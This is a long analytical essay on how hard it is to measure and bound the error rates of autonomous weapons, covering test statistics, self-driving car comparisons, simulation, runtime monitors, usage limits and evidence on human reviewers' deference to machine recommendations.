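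The Somalia figures from before Maven are closer to a human baseline. About one in seven strikes reportedly harmed civilians. But that figure includes both people whom American forces mistook for fighters and people who were near a real fighter, and only the first group was misidentified.

The US military and outside monitors also disagree widely about how many civilians US strikes in Somalia have killed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that US Africa Command said more than 100 strikes there since 2017 had killed no civilians, while Amnesty International alleged on the same day that five of those strikes had killed 14. For the whole campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, up to about 33 times the five that US forces had confirmed.

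Local reports can be wrong, and relatives may have reasons to deny that a dead man was a fighter. The military often has nobody on the ground to check. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards could also lead the government to count more dead civilians as combatants. A new system that harmed civilians in 5% of its strikes would look much better than the existing record if that record were Airwars' one in seven, but much worse if it were the military's zero.

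Even the number of strikes is uncertain. *Appendix A* (2023), a data appendix from a law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses Airwars' records to list 329 likely American strikes in Somalia. US Africa Command had claimed 245 of them.

A proper comparison would need strikes planned with and without the software, in the same place and under the same rules, all examined by the same investigators. It would also need to include the occasions when people or software decided not to attack. An easier method would be to show old drone footage to both soldiers and software and compare their answers with what investigators later established. However, the soldiers would be rested and safe, so they would probably do better than in battle.

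Armies have several reasons not to publish such data. Figures on missed targets could help an enemy learn which disguises work, and figures on wrong attacks invite protests and claims for compensation. Often the army doesn't have the figures itself. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. Missed targets are especially hard to count, because nobody records a fighter whom neither the software nor the soldiers noticed.

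Governments sometimes publish the number of strikes without the casualty figures needed to assess them. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia that year by 1 December 2026. But the command had stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

Legislators can force more disclosure. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes how the Pentagon, in a report required by Congress, accepted responsibility for those deaths, which occurred in Yemen in 2025. To allow a comparison between people and machines, such a report would also have to record which targets software proposed and how many of those proposals people rejected.

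## How many tests it takes to bound an error rate

Since combat records don't provide an error rate, an army could try to measure one before it deploys a weapon. It could drive harmless trucks past the checkpoint gun and count how often the gun would have fired. Zero errors in 100 tests would be encouraging, but a gun that wrongly fires on one harmless truck in 100, on average, would still pass all 100 tests 37% of the time.

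### What a clean run of tests proves

Call the gun's unknown error rate *p*. The chance that it handles one harmless truck correctly is 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance that it handles *n* trucks correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can't see *p*, but they can work out which value would make a clean run happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 is the 95% confidence bound on the error rate after *n* clean tests. A gun with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all, so testers can reject those higher rates. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out an error rate of *p* therefore takes about 3/*p* clean tests.

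If the gun makes one mistake, testers need more tests, because a bad gun is more likely to make at most one mistake than to make none. They add the chance of exactly one mistake to the chance of none and solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives about 4.7/*p* tests.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 470 |
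| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,000 |

Testers should decide beforehand how many errors they will allow. Suppose a company plans to test a gun 299 times, but discards the results and starts again whenever the gun makes a mistake. A gun with a 1% error rate would have about an even chance of completing an error-free series within 14 attempts.

The 95% means that a gun with a 1% error rate would get through all 299 tests without an error about one time in 20. The probability that this particular gun's error rate is below 1% is a different figure, because it also depends on what people knew about the gun before the tests. The 1% is an upper bound rather than an estimate, since a gun that errs once in 10,000 decisions would almost always pass all 299 tests, as a perfect gun would.

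A gun that meets the 1% standard can also fail the test. One that errs once in 1,000 decisions, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still make at least one mistake in 299 tests about a quarter of the time. To have a 90% chance of making none, a gun would need an error rate of about one in 2,800.

The tests also have to match the kind of decision in question. If all 299 trucks carried machine guns, the tests would measure how often the gun misses a target, but not how often it fires on a farmer.

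### A thousand weapons for a month

Suppose an army deploys 1,000 autonomous weapons and each makes ten decisions a day about whether to fire. In 30 days, they make 300,000 decisions. If 29,956 error-free tests have bounded the error rate at 0.01%, that bound still allows 30 wrong attacks in the month.

To keep the expected number of wrong attacks in the month to 0.1 or fewer, which means about a 10% chance of at least one, the army needs an error rate no higher than one in three million. Showing that the rate is this low takes about nine million tests without an error. If the limit of 0.1 applied to a whole year, it would take about 110 million.

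Running nine million tests on a test range would take 171 years at one test every ten minutes, day and night. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies side by side until one failed would still take 114 years.

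Their paper also contains a more hopeful calculation. Flight computers are hard to test partly because they process ten or more inputs a second, which gives them tens of thousands of chances to fail in every hour of flight. If a program received only one input a day and testers could try ten a second, they could expect to reach the same standard in 1.3 years. Our imaginary weapon makes only ten decisions a day. A computer that fed its software recorded or simulated scenes at ten a second would get through nine million in less than 11 days.

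So running nine million tests may be manageable for software on its own. The difficulty is making them represent what the weapon will meet in war.

### From wrong attacks to wars

The earlier rough calculation of how many wars a fleet would cause can be written as

*N* × *p* × *q*

where *N* is the number of decisions, *p* is the error rate and *q* is the chance that a wrong attack escalates into war. The table uses the same fleet for one month and assumes that the wrong attacks are independent. Its values for *q* are invented.

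| Chance that a wrong attack leads to war | Chance of war at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of war at 1 in 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3,300 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | About 95% | 1% |

A lower error rate helps in every row. But a fleet that has passed nine million tests is far more dangerous on a tense border than the less accurate fleet is where escalation is very unlikely. A government that knows *p* to six decimal places but has no estimate of *q* cannot tell which row describes its situation.

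Nobody can measure *q*, the chance that a wrong attack leads to war. By the formula for clean tests, historians would need records of 2,995 comparable attacks, none of which led to war, to establish that fewer than one in 1,000 does. There have been hardly any comparable attacks by autonomous weapons, and a long peaceful record from quiet years would be little evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

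Testing gives one limit on the risk of war that doesn't depend on *q*. Even if every wrong attack led to war, the chance of war couldn't exceed the expected number of wrong attacks. At one error in three million decisions, that limits the monthly risk to 10%. To lower that limit below one in 1,000 without assuming anything about escalation, the army would need about 900 million tests without an error.

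This limit covers only the attacks that the tests count as errors, so it excludes the shot at the lost patrol. The simple product also uses the same *q* for every wrong attack, although a common-mode failure would probably raise *q*.

### What self-driving cars could and couldn't prove

The same calculation applies to self-driving cars, for which there is much better data. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this.

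Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, those 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles because they would cause fewer deaths per mile. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

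Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached their first figure. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports 271 million miles without a human driver. But most of this evidence came from carrying passengers through cities, not from tests done before the cars were put into use.

Measuring the rate of common accidents took far fewer miles. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found that the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Quartz (2026) reports a 94% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles.

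When a company moves somewhere new, it has little evidence at first about how often its cars will have severe crashes there. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Even if Waymo had none, a driver only as safe as a human would have matched that record about 30% of the time.

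An army would struggle to copy this approach. Waymo can drive in real traffic every day, but a weapon meets its real operating conditions only in a war, when its mistakes kill people. Quartz notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, stresses that remote staff interpret difficult scenes or take over, and that no company operates a car that truly drives itself. The crash rates therefore describe cars and staff together, whereas a drone that has lost its radio link would have to operate without such help.

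### Tests that repeat one another

The formula works only if each test adds fresh information. Suppose the army drives 3,000 trucks past the gun over ten summer days. This counts as 3,000 tests if the gun's mistakes depend on the truck, but only ten if they depend on the weather. Ten days without a mistake show, with 95% confidence, only that the fault would appear on fewer than 26% of days. Similarly, showing one truck to 1,000 guns that run identical software is much closer to one test than to 1,000.

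Weng, Capito and colleagues write in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) that tests of modern robots "routinely" violate the assumption that trials are independent and run under the same conditions. Testers who ignore this may run too few tests and report a bound on the error rate that is too low.

Engineers might try to save tests by having separately written programs vote. Suppose three programs each wrongly output "fire" once in 1,000 decisions, and the weapon fires only if at least two agree. If their errors were independent, the weapon would wrongly fire about three times in a million decisions. Testers could then establish that rate with about 3,000 error-free tests of each program instead of a million of the whole weapon.

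Butler and Finelli explain that this shortcut fails because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Checking for joint failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system. For example, if each version failed once in 10,000 hours and two failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

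Voting may still make the weapon safer, but nobody can claim the very low error rate that comes from multiplying the separate rates.

### Conditions nobody knows how to sample

Suppose the gun errs on 0.01% of harmless trucks in daylight and 1% at dusk. If 1% of the test trucks arrive at dusk, the gun's overall error rate in testing is about 0.02%. If 20% of the trucks at the border arrive at dusk, its error rate there is about 0.2%. Running more tests with the same mix of conditions would estimate the 0.02% rate more precisely, but it would not measure the rate at the border.

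Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) that this problem is fundamental. They write that statistical sampling won't work because how often each combination of circumstances occurs is probably unknown, "even in the absence of an adversary". (This is David Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, or IDA, which advises the Pentagon, not the philosopher quoted earlier.)

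The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists circumstances an autonomous system might face, including humidity, sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife, pedestrians, friendly units and whatever the enemy might do. It estimates that their combinations could easily run to billions or trillions, and says that this effectively rules out comprehensive testing of the whole system.

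An opinion poll can be accurate without asking everybody. Similarly, 299 trucks would bound the error rate at 1% even if there were trillions of possible scenes, as long as testers drew the trucks at random from those the gun will actually meet. The serious problem is that testers have no equivalent of a pollster's list of voters, because nobody knows what mix of situations the next war will bring.

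Testers also can't include conditions nobody has thought of. According to Cummings, developers of self-driving cars had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17% of the crashes studied in California in 2023. Phantom objects and the unexpected actions of other people, which caused the other 83%, emerged only on real roads. Tests based on the developers' expectations would have concentrated on the causes of a minority of the crashes.

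An army can reduce this gap by recording footage from its border cameras for a year and drawing tests from it. The resulting bound would be meaningful for an ordinary year at that border, but much less useful for the first week of a war, when civilians flee along the road in vehicles they have never used there.

### Updates, answer keys and enemies

The bound applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If engineers change the software, they can't assume the old clean tests still count, because the change may have introduced a new fault. They can rerun the old cases (regression testing) to check whether the change broke anything. But once they have adjusted the software until it passes those cases, the cases no longer resemble a random sample of the situations it will face. If a company updated the weapon every 30 days and wanted nine million fresh tests each time, it would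 need to run 300,000 a day.

Engineers could instead predict how reliable the software will become as they fix its faults, but reaching the required reliability could still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this method on data from a real program, which failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage recorded and on less than 0.1% after engineers had removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight-computer standard after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would be rarer than the last and take longer to appear, so waiting for the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

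Some systems may also keep learning after an army deploys them. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) points out that testers would then have to predict how the weapon might change as well as measure its current behavior. An army could avoid this by switching off learning in the field, but it would then adapt more slowly.

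Testers also have to know the right answer to every test. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. If a person spent one minute on each of nine million cases, checking them would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work. A prepared answer key is faster, but if one entry in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect weapon would appear to make 9,000 mistakes. People could investigate those, but they would have no reason to look at cases in which the weapon and the key gave the same wrong answer.

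Cases with no agreed answer, such as the bombed factory in Iraq, can't count towards an error rate at all.

An enemy can also make a measured error rate unreliable by deliberately triggering the errors. Suppose the gun makes only one kind of mistake, firing when an irrigation pipe sticks out at a certain angle, and that this happens with one truck in three million. Nine million tests would probably include a few such trucks, but even an accurate count of them wouldn't predict the error rate after an enemy discovered the flaw. The enemy could put a pipe at that angle on every truck, raising the error rate to nearly 100%.

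Haugh and colleagues give the example of illusions that repeatedly trigger an uncrewed aircraft's collision-avoidance software but might work much less well on a human pilot. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, observes that testing of military systems is never really complete because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine them. The error rate may therefore rise above what last year's tests found, even if the weapon and the border stay the same.

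### What simulation adds

Engineers can use a simulator to run 10,000 tests of how the gun responds to a child running into the road at dusk, in snow, without putting a real child at risk. The guidebook says that simulations running faster than real time could cover trillions of scenarios. It recommends starting with large batches of cheap simulated tests to find the conditions that matter most, then running the expensive live tests under those conditions. If the live results differ from the simulation, engineers correct the model and repeat the process.

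This is a sensible way to use a limited number of live tests, but they are still needed. If the weapon makes a mistake in a real scene, either it makes one in the simulated scene too or it behaves differently in the two. So the real error rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the share of scenes in which the weapon's behaviour differs.

Suppose the weapon makes no mistakes in nine million simulated scenes, but in one scene in 10,000 it behaves differently in reality than in simulation. Its real error rate could then be as high as about one in 10,000, enough for 30 wrong attacks in the fleet's first month. Showing that the mismatch is no larger than this would take 29,956 live comparisons without a disagreement. Lowering that limit to one in three million would take nine million live comparisons, unless engineers had another good reason to trust the simulator.

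The guidebook acknowledges this "reality gap" and describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. Cummings goes further and argues that simulation alone cannot make a machine-learning system ready for deployment. Cummings wants governments to share the cost of physical test ranges, because companies that test weapons only in simulation may never find some of the weapons' faults.

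### Why a search for failures gives no rate

Random tests are an inefficient way to find rare faults. If the gun fails once in a million ordinary scenes, most testers will never see it fail. They can find more faults by searching for them deliberately, such as by looking for small changes to a scene that flip the gun's decision, or by having people try to fool it. The guidebook calls for both. It also advises testers to skip scenes that they already know the weapon will easily pass or certainly fail, since they would learn little from them.

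Suppose such a search produces 1,000 difficult scenes and the gun makes a mistake in 40 of them. That 4% error rate is a poor estimate of its error rate at the border, which depends partly on how often scenes this difficult occur there. They would contribute about four errors per million decisions if they make up one real scene in 10,000, and about 400 if they make up one in 100. Errors in easier scenes would add to either total.

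Statisticians can turn the results of a biased search into an error rate by using importance sampling. If testers show difficult scenes 1,000 times as often as they occur in reality, they count each failure in those scenes as a thousandth of a failure. In Weng and colleagues' notation, each result gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is now how often scene *x* occurs in reality and *q*(*x*) is how often it occurs in the tests. This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. But testers have to know *p*(*x*), which the IDA paper says is probably unknown. If difficult scenes are ten times as common as the testers think, those scenes will contribute ten times what the testers calculate to the error rate.

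The method can be unstable in practice too. Weng and colleagues repeatedly ran an accelerated test of this sort, using its creators' own code, on one automated driving system. Each run continued until its estimate met the same standard of precision, yet the estimates differed considerably. Their correction makes repeated runs agree, but it can't supply the missing facts about how often each scene occurs in the world.

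A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The gun may be very good, or the searchers may not have thought of the right tests. Searches are mainly useful for finding faults that engineers can then fix, which may save more lives than a precise error rate would. Wood defends testing for this reason and warns that a public outcry over every failure would teach companies to hide them. A company that searches hard will report more failures than one that searches less with the same weapon, so a government that compares the two counts could easily buy the worse-tested weapon.

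### Reliability claims that go beyond the tests

Armies already accept some risks that they can't measure by testing. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of weapons that contain explosives, for which analysts commonly have to show that the chance of a catastrophic accident is below one in a million or even one in ten million. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm a probability that low, so analysts combine test results with other evidence to argue that the weapon is dependable. The IDA paper recommends the same approach for autonomous systems.

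Testing independent safeguards separately is the best reply to anyone who demands nine million clean tests before a weapon can go into service, but it works better for explosives than for learned software. Suppose a bomb has two mechanical safety catches, each of which fails once in 1,000 times for unrelated reasons. A few thousand tests of each catch would support a claim that both fail together about once in a million times. Engineers understand the physics of the catches and can keep a fault in one from affecting the other. The guidebook says that some learned software may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts its output, and Butler and Finelli show that it is dangerous to assume that separate programs fail independently.

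Mathematical proof can establish some properties without any sampling. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weapon that cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Engineers can state that rule exactly, but nobody can write an equally exact definition of a person trying to surrender.

The guidebook recommends combining simulations, proofs, live tests and other evidence, since no single method is enough. It also recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers give weight to earlier evidence. If that evidence counted as six million clean tests, three million new clean tests would complete the nine million. Most of the claim would then depend on someone's judgment of how much the earlier evidence is worth. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of software reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". If the earlier evidence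 were worth nothing, the three million new tests would still bound the error rate at one in a million, or 0.3 wrong attacks a month for the imaginary fleet, provided that those tests resembled the war.

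## Limits on use, machine checks and human supervision

An army that can't show how rarely its weapons err can still limit the damage their errors do. Suppose it loads the checkpoint gun with five rounds, each able to destroy one vehicle, and a soldier has to walk out to reload it. If a fault makes the software label every vehicle a target, the gun destroys the next five and stops. If the software errs on 1% of harmless vehicles, the gun runs out after about 500 of them have passed. Either way, it can make at most five wrong attacks before a soldier reloads it, and the army can establish that limit by counting the rounds.

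The cap applies to each gun separately, though. A thousand guns with a common fault could make 5,000 wrong attacks in a morning, and to keep the total at 250 the army could switch on only 50 of them. The cap also doesn't limit the consequences of each attack. On the tense border, where one wrong attack in ten leads to war, five would carry a 41% risk of war even if each were a separate event. An enemy who knew the limit could also use it up with five cheap decoys just before the real missiles reached a ship, so no navy would accept such a low limit on its missile defences.

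### Area, time and type of target

The US military has limited its autonomous weapons in other ways for decades. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that held a torpedo and released it when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and avoided them. CAPTOR was safe mainly because of where the navy put it, so a software error had few chances to harm civilians or friendly submarines.

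On land, a weapon that searches a larger area is much more likely to attack a harmless vehicle. Suppose an area contains two harmless vehicles per square mile, and a weapon wrongly attacks 1% of those it examines. If it finds no real target first, it has an 18% chance of attacking a harmless vehicle when it searches 10 square miles, and a 71% chance when it searches 62.

The second figure is the search area of LOCAAS, a small American weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to find hidden missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It did well in tests, but CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders never put it into service because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially in wider or longer searches. A radio link to an operator would have helped, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something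 new to attack. A smaller search area would also have reduced the risk, but the weapon was designed to find launchers whose exact locations were unknown.

Limiting a weapon to an area works only if commanders know what is in that area. A valley that was empty on Monday may be full of refugees on Thursday. Time limits help because they stop a weapon from acting on an old decision, and a timer is much easier to test than a classifier. If the checkpoint gun switched itself off every 24 hours, an officer would have to decide each morning whether to switch it on again, and an officer who had heard about the coming ceasefire might have left it off on the day of the lost patrol. But after 200 quiet mornings, an officer may restart the gun without thinking.

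Limits on the type of target are weaker, because the weapon's software has to recognise the type. A gun programmed to attack only vehicles that carry a machine gun would still have mistaken the farmer's irrigation pipe for one and fired. Such a limit works best when the permitted targets differ physically from everything nearby, as a submarine differs from a fishing boat.

### What a proof can cover

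Engineers can sometimes prove that software obeys a rule in every possible case, including cases nobody has tested. For example, the rule might be that a gun never fires at a point more than 300 metres away. A short program between the recognition software and the firing circuit could block the firing signal whenever the aiming point is beyond that distance. The Department of Defense's test guidebook describes two ways to prove that such a program works. In model checking, an automated tool checks every state that a finite model of the program can reach for violations of the rule. In theorem proving, engineers prove mathematically that the rule follows from the program's design.

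The proof holds whatever the recognition software does. If the software labels a cloud a tank, the gun still won't fire beyond 300 metres, so nobody has to understand how the software works. The proof does assume that the gun's sensors report its aim correctly and that no other route leads to the firing circuit. Those assumptions are fairly safe for a gun bolted to the ground, but less so for a drone that finds its position from satellite signals. If an enemy fakes the signals so that the drone's calculated position is off by two kilometres, the drone will stay within the boundary on its own map but attack two kilometres outside the real one.

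Nobody can prove in the same way that the gun never fires at a civilian. The program can check a boundary by comparing two numbers, but whether somebody is a combatant depends on what that person is doing and why, and there is no exact formula for that. Engineers could prove that the gun never fires unless its software has produced the label "combatant" with a score above 0.95, but this would not have saved the farmer, because the proof doesn't show that the label is correct.

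In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to extend such guarantees to systems that act on camera images. They first divide the places a machine can be into small cells, collect many of its position estimates in each cell and calculate a range for how often each size of error occurs. A model checker then searches for the worst behaviour that these ranges allow, which gives a minimum chance of a safe run. Finally, they collect data in a new environment and calculate how likely it is that the machine's errors there still fall within the old ranges. The result is a guarantee such as 70% confidence that at least 58% of runs will be safe.

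The researchers tried this on two simple simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to reach a point without hitting a barrier. The method guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs under the original conditions, and the agent succeeded every time, so the guarantee was true but very cautious. When the researchers added a large constant error to the agent's estimates, its success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the method's confidence that the old model still applied correctly dropped from 65–78% to zero. But they left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the original conditions, and a weapon would probably meet many shifts of that size.

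The guarantee holds only if engineers know exactly how the machine turns an estimate into an action and how that action changes its position. The samples must also be independent, and some data must come from the new environment, which for a weapon could mean the first week of a war. Peper and colleagues use the median to summarise their confidence across all the cells, so up to half of the cells could fit worse than that figure suggests, and rare situations matter most here. Even the two toy tasks needed models with about 16,000 and 23,000 possible transitions.

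The method also needs the correct answer for every sample. This is easy to get for a simulated car's position, because the simulator records it. Somebody would have to decide who is a combatant in each sample, with the same difficulties as supplying correct answers for ordinary testing.

### Blocking attacks in unfamiliar conditions

Another option is runtime assurance, the guidebook's term for a separate monitor that watches the weapon while it runs and stops it if something looks wrong. For example, a monitor could compare each camera image with the images used in training and keep the gun from firing if they differ too much.

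Suppose 1% of scenes are unfamiliar, and the gun wrongly fires in 10% of those but in only 0.01% of familiar ones. Its overall error rate is about 0.11%, nearly all of it from unfamiliar scenes. A monitor that stopped the gun from firing in 90% of unfamiliar scenes would reduce the rate to about 0.02%. Such a monitor is fairly simple, and its designers don't need to know why the gun makes mistakes.

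The 90% is hard to establish, though, because testers would need a fair sample of scenes that nobody has anticipated. The guidebook calls it a "significant challenge" to define the safe region when many conditions vary at once and to check it in real time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that failures in new surroundings can be hard to detect because people only partly understand how the models reach their decisions. The weapon's own confidence score is a poor substitute for a monitor because it can be high even when the weapon is usually wrong, as with the Air Force program that was 90% confident and about 25% accurate.

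A monitor also misses errors in scenes that look ordinary, such as the lost patrol driving a familiar kind of truck down a familiar road. Blocking a weapon is safe only if doing nothing is. The checkpoint gun can hold fire and call a sergeant, but a ship whose missile defences shut down in strange weather may sink. An enemy who discovered what triggers the monitor could switch the weapon off at will. If the monitor also blocked the weapon in many ordinary scenes, soldiers would soon look for a way to disable the monitor.

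### How many errors a reviewer removes

The most common proposal is to have a person check each attack. Suppose 2% of the attacks a system proposes are wrong. A reviewer who judges independently and catches 90% of the wrong ones reduces the error rate to 0.2%. A reviewer who usually defers to the machine and catches 20% reduces it only to 1.6%.

| Share of wrong proposals the reviewer catches | Wrong attacks per 10,000 proposals if 2% are wrong | Wrong attacks per 10,000 proposals if 1% are wrong |
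|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 |

A more accurate system can lead to more wrong attacks if its human reviewer trusts it more and catches a smaller share of its errors. If an army cuts the system's error rate from 2% to 1%, but the reviewer then catches 20% of errors instead of 90%, wrong attacks rise from 20 to 80 per 10,000 decisions. The reviewer would have to catch 80% of errors to keep the number at 20.

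People tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them, a habit known as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people make more such errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

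Human supervision improves the error rate only if the reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones. A reviewer who rejected half of them at random would halve the number of wrong attacks, but 2% of the remaining attacks would still be wrong, and the army would lose half its real targets. Supervision also can't correct what the system leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that software can narrow the options before a commander knows there is a choice, so nobody considers the alternatives.

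### What experiments show about deference

Some experiments find that people defer to machines a great deal. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants who were not recruited from the military. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

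When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases dropped from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41%. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

But once the mark had gone, the participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion. Changing an uncertain answer can be reasonable if the adviser might know better. Holbrook and colleagues found that people who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start. They also stress that their task did not resemble real military procedures.

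Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin studied how people respond to advice they can check for themselves. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

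The researchers estimate that in the easier rounds, where all the features could be checked, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3% of cases when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. These percentages exclude people who were already wrong and whose answer the bad advice confirmed, so they understate how many errors both groups would have let through. The cadets also did better in practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), although the estimate adjusts for this. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, by which time AI was more familiar.

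The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively. That is sensible if the testing was good, but it means an exaggerated claim about a system's reliability could weaken the supervision meant to catch its mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and take this as evidence of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high, because it counts everyone who did not switch after correct advice, apparently including people whose first answer was already right, judging by the number of trials.

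The best evidence for aversion to algorithms comes from soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real targeting system, according to its abstract, reprinted in the Schneier on Security post *AI for Military Support* (2026). They showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently describing the same research, reports that people approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software.

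This seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But soldiers who don't approve every suggestion may still miss errors. Someone who distrusts every proposal that might kill civilians could still accept a wrong identification in an empty field. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often said that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and none described following the robot blindly. People may reject a machine's moral advice and still believe it when it identifies an object as a machine gun.

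The closest match to the 20% reviewer comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These readers were trained and could see the mammograms themselves, so access to the evidence isn't always enough for a reviewer to catch errors.

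Experiments with rested volunteers probably make human supervision look more reliable than it is. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, which simulated the detection of underwater threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* found that imperfect aids can still be useful. In its visual search task, boxes drawn by a mock AI helped people find targets even when only half the boxes were right.

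The experiments' results vary too much to give a single figure, valid for every army, for the rate at which reviewers catch errors. An army could measure its own rate by secretly mixing wrong proposals into its reviewers' ordinary work, with the final firing step disabled for those proposals. The test would cover only the kinds of error the army had thought to include.

### The time a reviewer needs

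If a careful check takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can handle 120 proposals an hour. Checking 1,000 targets an hour would take nine reviewers working without a break, which an army can provide. But adding reviewers doesn't shorten each check. A cruise missile five kilometres away and flying at 250 metres a second will arrive in 20 seconds, before a 30-second check is finished.

A ship's crew in that position has to let the defences fire automatically while somebody watches. The damage from a fault then depends on how quickly that person reacts. If a faulty gun fires every two seconds and its supervisor needs 12 seconds to notice, understand and press the button, the gun will fire about six times, so a five-round limit would stop it sooner than the supervisor could.

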